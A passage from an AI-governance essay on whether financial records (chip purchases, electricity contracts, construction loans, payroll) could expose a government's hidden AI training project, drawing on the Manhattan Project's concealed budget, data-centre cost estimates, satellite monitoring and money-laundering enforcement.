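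For some companies, state funds seem to be a poor substitute for private capital. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024), in *Investing with the Government*, asked managers of private investment funds in China to rate possible investors in their own funds. On average they preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked government investors most. The managers worried about political interference. If AI founders feel the same way, state money has drawbacks for them beyond its financial terms.

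However, China no longer depends on Americans for private investment expertise. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, separated from its Chinese business in 2023. The Chinese firm, now called HongShan, kept its partners and contacts and has backed the developer Moonshot AI. The American rule limits how HongShan can use American investors' money, but the firm keeps the expertise it has gained.

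The argument about expertise is harder to apply to DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng paid for its early models with profits from his own hedge fund and did not rely on outside venture capital, American or Chinese. Losing American investors is less likely to hurt a company like DeepSeek than a start-up that needs help selling abroad or hiring foreign researchers. Such start-ups also have the most reason to leave China, as Manus did.

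## Can financial records reveal a hidden AI project?

A legislature can't refuse money to a project it doesn't know about, and a lender can't attach conditions to one. A government or company might therefore hide a whole project to escape the controls described so far. The United States did this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

### How the United States hid the cost of the bomb

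At first the War Department paid for the bomb from broad accounts that Congress had approved for the war. Robert Patterson, the department's second-in-command, wrote in a secret note to his superior that the money came from the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund he supervised for "Expediting Production" (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*).

By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead and wanted more money than they could take from these accounts, so they asked the leaders of Congress for $800 million. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* interviews Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the request. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for, and they put it in the military spending bill under "expediting production". One senator learned of a secret meeting about the request by telephone an hour beforehand and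 was told not to tell even his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no one who had questioned the item.

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That was about 0.65% of what the United States spent on the war. The factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, took 84% of the money, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, took 4%.

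The factories were much harder to hide than the budget item. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. By February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people, and Patterson complained that members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman had tried to visit Hanford, but the War Department turned it away. Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee that approved military spending, threatened to demand an investigation.

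Patterson proposed to satisfy Engel with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial buildings. The figures would have been accurate, but Engel would have learned almost nothing about the bomb from them. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a department spent its money on roads without learning what the roads are for.

The secret also depended on wartime conditions. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, once caught a colleague telling a reporter about the money and persuaded the reporter not to publish. Even so, the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project became a model for the secret "black" budgets of the Cold War. Funding of this kind later kept parts of Total Information Awareness running.

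### What would a hidden AI project cost today?

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power station. Quartz (2026) reported that five AI data centres were due to reach that size during the year, so a hidden one of that size would be comparable to the largest public ones.

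The estimate is for a data centre that an American cloud company owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Epoch AI warns that real costs vary with design, location and power source. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

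Suppose a government takes two years to build the data centre, uses it for one year, and employs 1,000 people throughout at a cost of $300,000 each a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, buildings and electrical equipment | 1 gigawatt at $38 billion | $38.0 billion |
| Running the data centre | 1 year at $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 people × $300,000 × 3 years | $0.9 billion |
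| Total | | $39.8 billion |

That comes to about $13.3 billion a year, or 5.3% of China's published 2025 defence budget of about $249 billion. This is roughly eight times the Manhattan Project's share of American war spending. The share would be lower if, as most outside analysts believe, China spends more on its military than it reports. France would have to hide nearly a quarter of its defence budget, which is about €50 billion.

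A smaller project would be easier to conceal. With a tenth of the computing power and the same staff, the cost falls to about $4.8 billion over three years, or 0.6% of China's defence budget each year. But a training run that takes three months on the full data centre would take two and a half years on the small one. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has also doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that rate it would grow almost elevenfold during two years of construction. A hidden developer would have to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier, and each purchase could expose the project.

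### Which records could expose it?

Six kinds of record might contain evidence of a hidden project. All of them also cover plenty of ordinary business.

| Record | Who holds it | Who could compel disclosure | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The company and its auditor, or a government department | Securities regulators and courts; for public money, legislatures and national auditors | Classified defence research |
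| Reports of suspicious payments | Banks and the government agency that collects the reports | Financial regulators and prosecutors | Imports of expensive factory equipment |
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers, server makers and customs offices | Export and customs authorities | A cloud company that is expanding |
| Construction loans | Lenders and the company that owns the site | Bank supervisors and courts | A commercial data centre or chip factory |
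| Electricity contracts | Power companies and grid operators | Energy regulators | An aluminium smelter or a bitcoin mine |
| Payroll | Employers and tax authorities | Tax authorities and courts | A hedge fund hiring the same engineers |

Records of chip purchases are probably the most useful for finding a hidden AI project, because computing hardware accounts for most of the project's cost and few companies make it. A buyer can divide its orders among several front companies, which is one reason for know-your-customer rules. If a country makes its own chips, foreign suppliers have no order to report.

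An electricity contract is harder to divide because all the power goes to one site. A data centre running at a steady gigawatt uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. The owner could avoid the contract by building its own power station, but would then have to buy turbines and fuel from suppliers.

A hidden project's payroll would be easy to miss. Staff make up only about 2% of the cost in the example, and engineers' payslips don't show which model they trained. Researchers can reveal a project in other ways, such as by no longer publishing. From 1940 a committee of American scientists persuaded most of their colleagues to withhold papers on uranium fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the papers had stopped, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

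Accounts alone can leave large gaps, as the separate companies that borrow for AI developers have shown. Investigators learn more by comparing accounts with other records. A company that claims to run a warehouse might have an innocent reason to borrow $5 billion, but it would struggle to explain why it also needs a gigawatt of electricity.

The powers in the table work best against a private company hiding something from its own government. A government hiding its own project can tell its regulators not to ask for records. Foreign investigators then need records from outside the country. The United States, for example, can demand documents from a foreign bank that keeps an account at an American bank, and can cut off that account if the foreign bank refuses. But if the government hiding the project pays domestic builders through domestic banks in its own currency, no foreign bank has to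 handle the money.

### How lenders check construction from space

Lenders have begun using satellite images to check whether borrowers are building data centres on time. The rating company Moody's explains that a finished building may still earn nothing until it has power, its systems have been tested and the tenant has accepted the computers. A delay at any of these stages can postpone the rent that repays the loan. Lenders can see from the images that work has fallen behind before the borrower reports it.

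Moody's reports that Kayrros, a company that analyses satellite images, found that a meaningful share of data centre projects differed from their announced timelines. Moody's gives no exact rate and cautions that another company could reach different results with other images or methods. Satellite images also show roofs and substations better than they show whether a data centre's servers work.

Financial records could narrow the search for a secret data centre. If a company has paid for 20 large transformers, for example, investigators can point a satellite at the delivery address. Otherwise they may have to search a whole country, with no announced timeline to compare with the pictures, whereas a lender knows the address and the promised opening date before it orders an image. Epoch AI follows large American sites by combining satellite images with permits and company disclosures, but a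 government hiding a project would falsify or withhold those documents.

A government that funds a project without borrowing also has no lender monitoring the site. Commercial lenders' monitoring shows that outsiders can follow a known building project, but finding an unknown one is harder.

### Could an AI treaty rely on financial intelligence?

If countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence as one of ten ways to find out, and groups it with methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellite surveillance and customs data analysis.

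Other work on verification gives money much less attention. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concentrates on chips and mentions banks' checks against money laundering only as a precedent for private companies verifying their customers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, but they list which known computers to monitor, and how, as open research questions.

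Nobody is publicly known to have tested whether financial records can reveal a hidden AI project. Researchers could run a test without a treaty by mixing the records of real data centres with those of factories and warehouses, removing the names, and asking analysts to pick out the data centres. The number of wrong picks would matter as much as the number of data centres found.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large building projects and one of them is a secret AI data centre. A method that has a 90% chance of flagging the secret one, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, would produce about 50 false alarms. Any flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the right one. The list of flagged sites could still help inspectors who can visit 50 sites, but a flag would be poor grounds for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

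### What money-laundering checks miss

Banks have decades of experience looking for hidden money, with discouraging results. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The share they detect must be higher, since they can't always seize the money they detect.

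In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) tested how easily a customer can set up a company without being identified. Posing as consultants who wanted anonymous companies, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies in 182 countries. International rules required these firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, including 22% in which it asked for none. A hidden AI project could order equipment through such companies. Sanctions checks might not catch them, since banks mainly compare customers with lists of known names and their known owners, and a new front company may have no visible link to either.

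Very large sums can also go unchallenged. Between 2007 and 2015 the Estonian branch of Danske Bank handled about €200 billion for foreign customers, more than five times the cost of the data centre in the example. The bank later judged much of that money suspicious. An employee raised the alarm in 2013, but the business continued for about two more years.

A secret AI developer is probably more likely to be noticed than a money launderer, because it has to buy particular machines from a small number of suppliers, while a launderer can move funds through almost any business. Without a test, any estimate of the difference is a guess. But a government can help a secret project in ways that few criminals can arrange, for instance by classifying its contracts.

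### Why existing computers are harder to monitor

A new data centre involves years of unusual spending before anyone can train a model in it, while using existing computers requires almost no new spending. Suppose a cloud company has five gigawatts of data centres and secretly assigns a fifth of its machines to a banned training run. It buys no chips, takes out no loan and hires no builders, and its electricity bill barely changes. It loses the rent it could have charged for those machines, but it could blame weak demand or record the work as ordinary research.

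The same invoice can also cover very different work. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for 100 days might use them to answer customers' questions or to train a model, and the price could be the same. The developer could even do both under one contract, so an investigator with records of every payment might learn only how much computing it had bought.

Better measuring devices would solve part of this problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could record how much power chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute. More advanced hardware might prove what a chip had done without exposing the developer's secrets. Expert estimates of how hard this would be range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also proposes protecting employees who report what their company is doing. An engineer who had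 worked on the training run could identify it without financial records.
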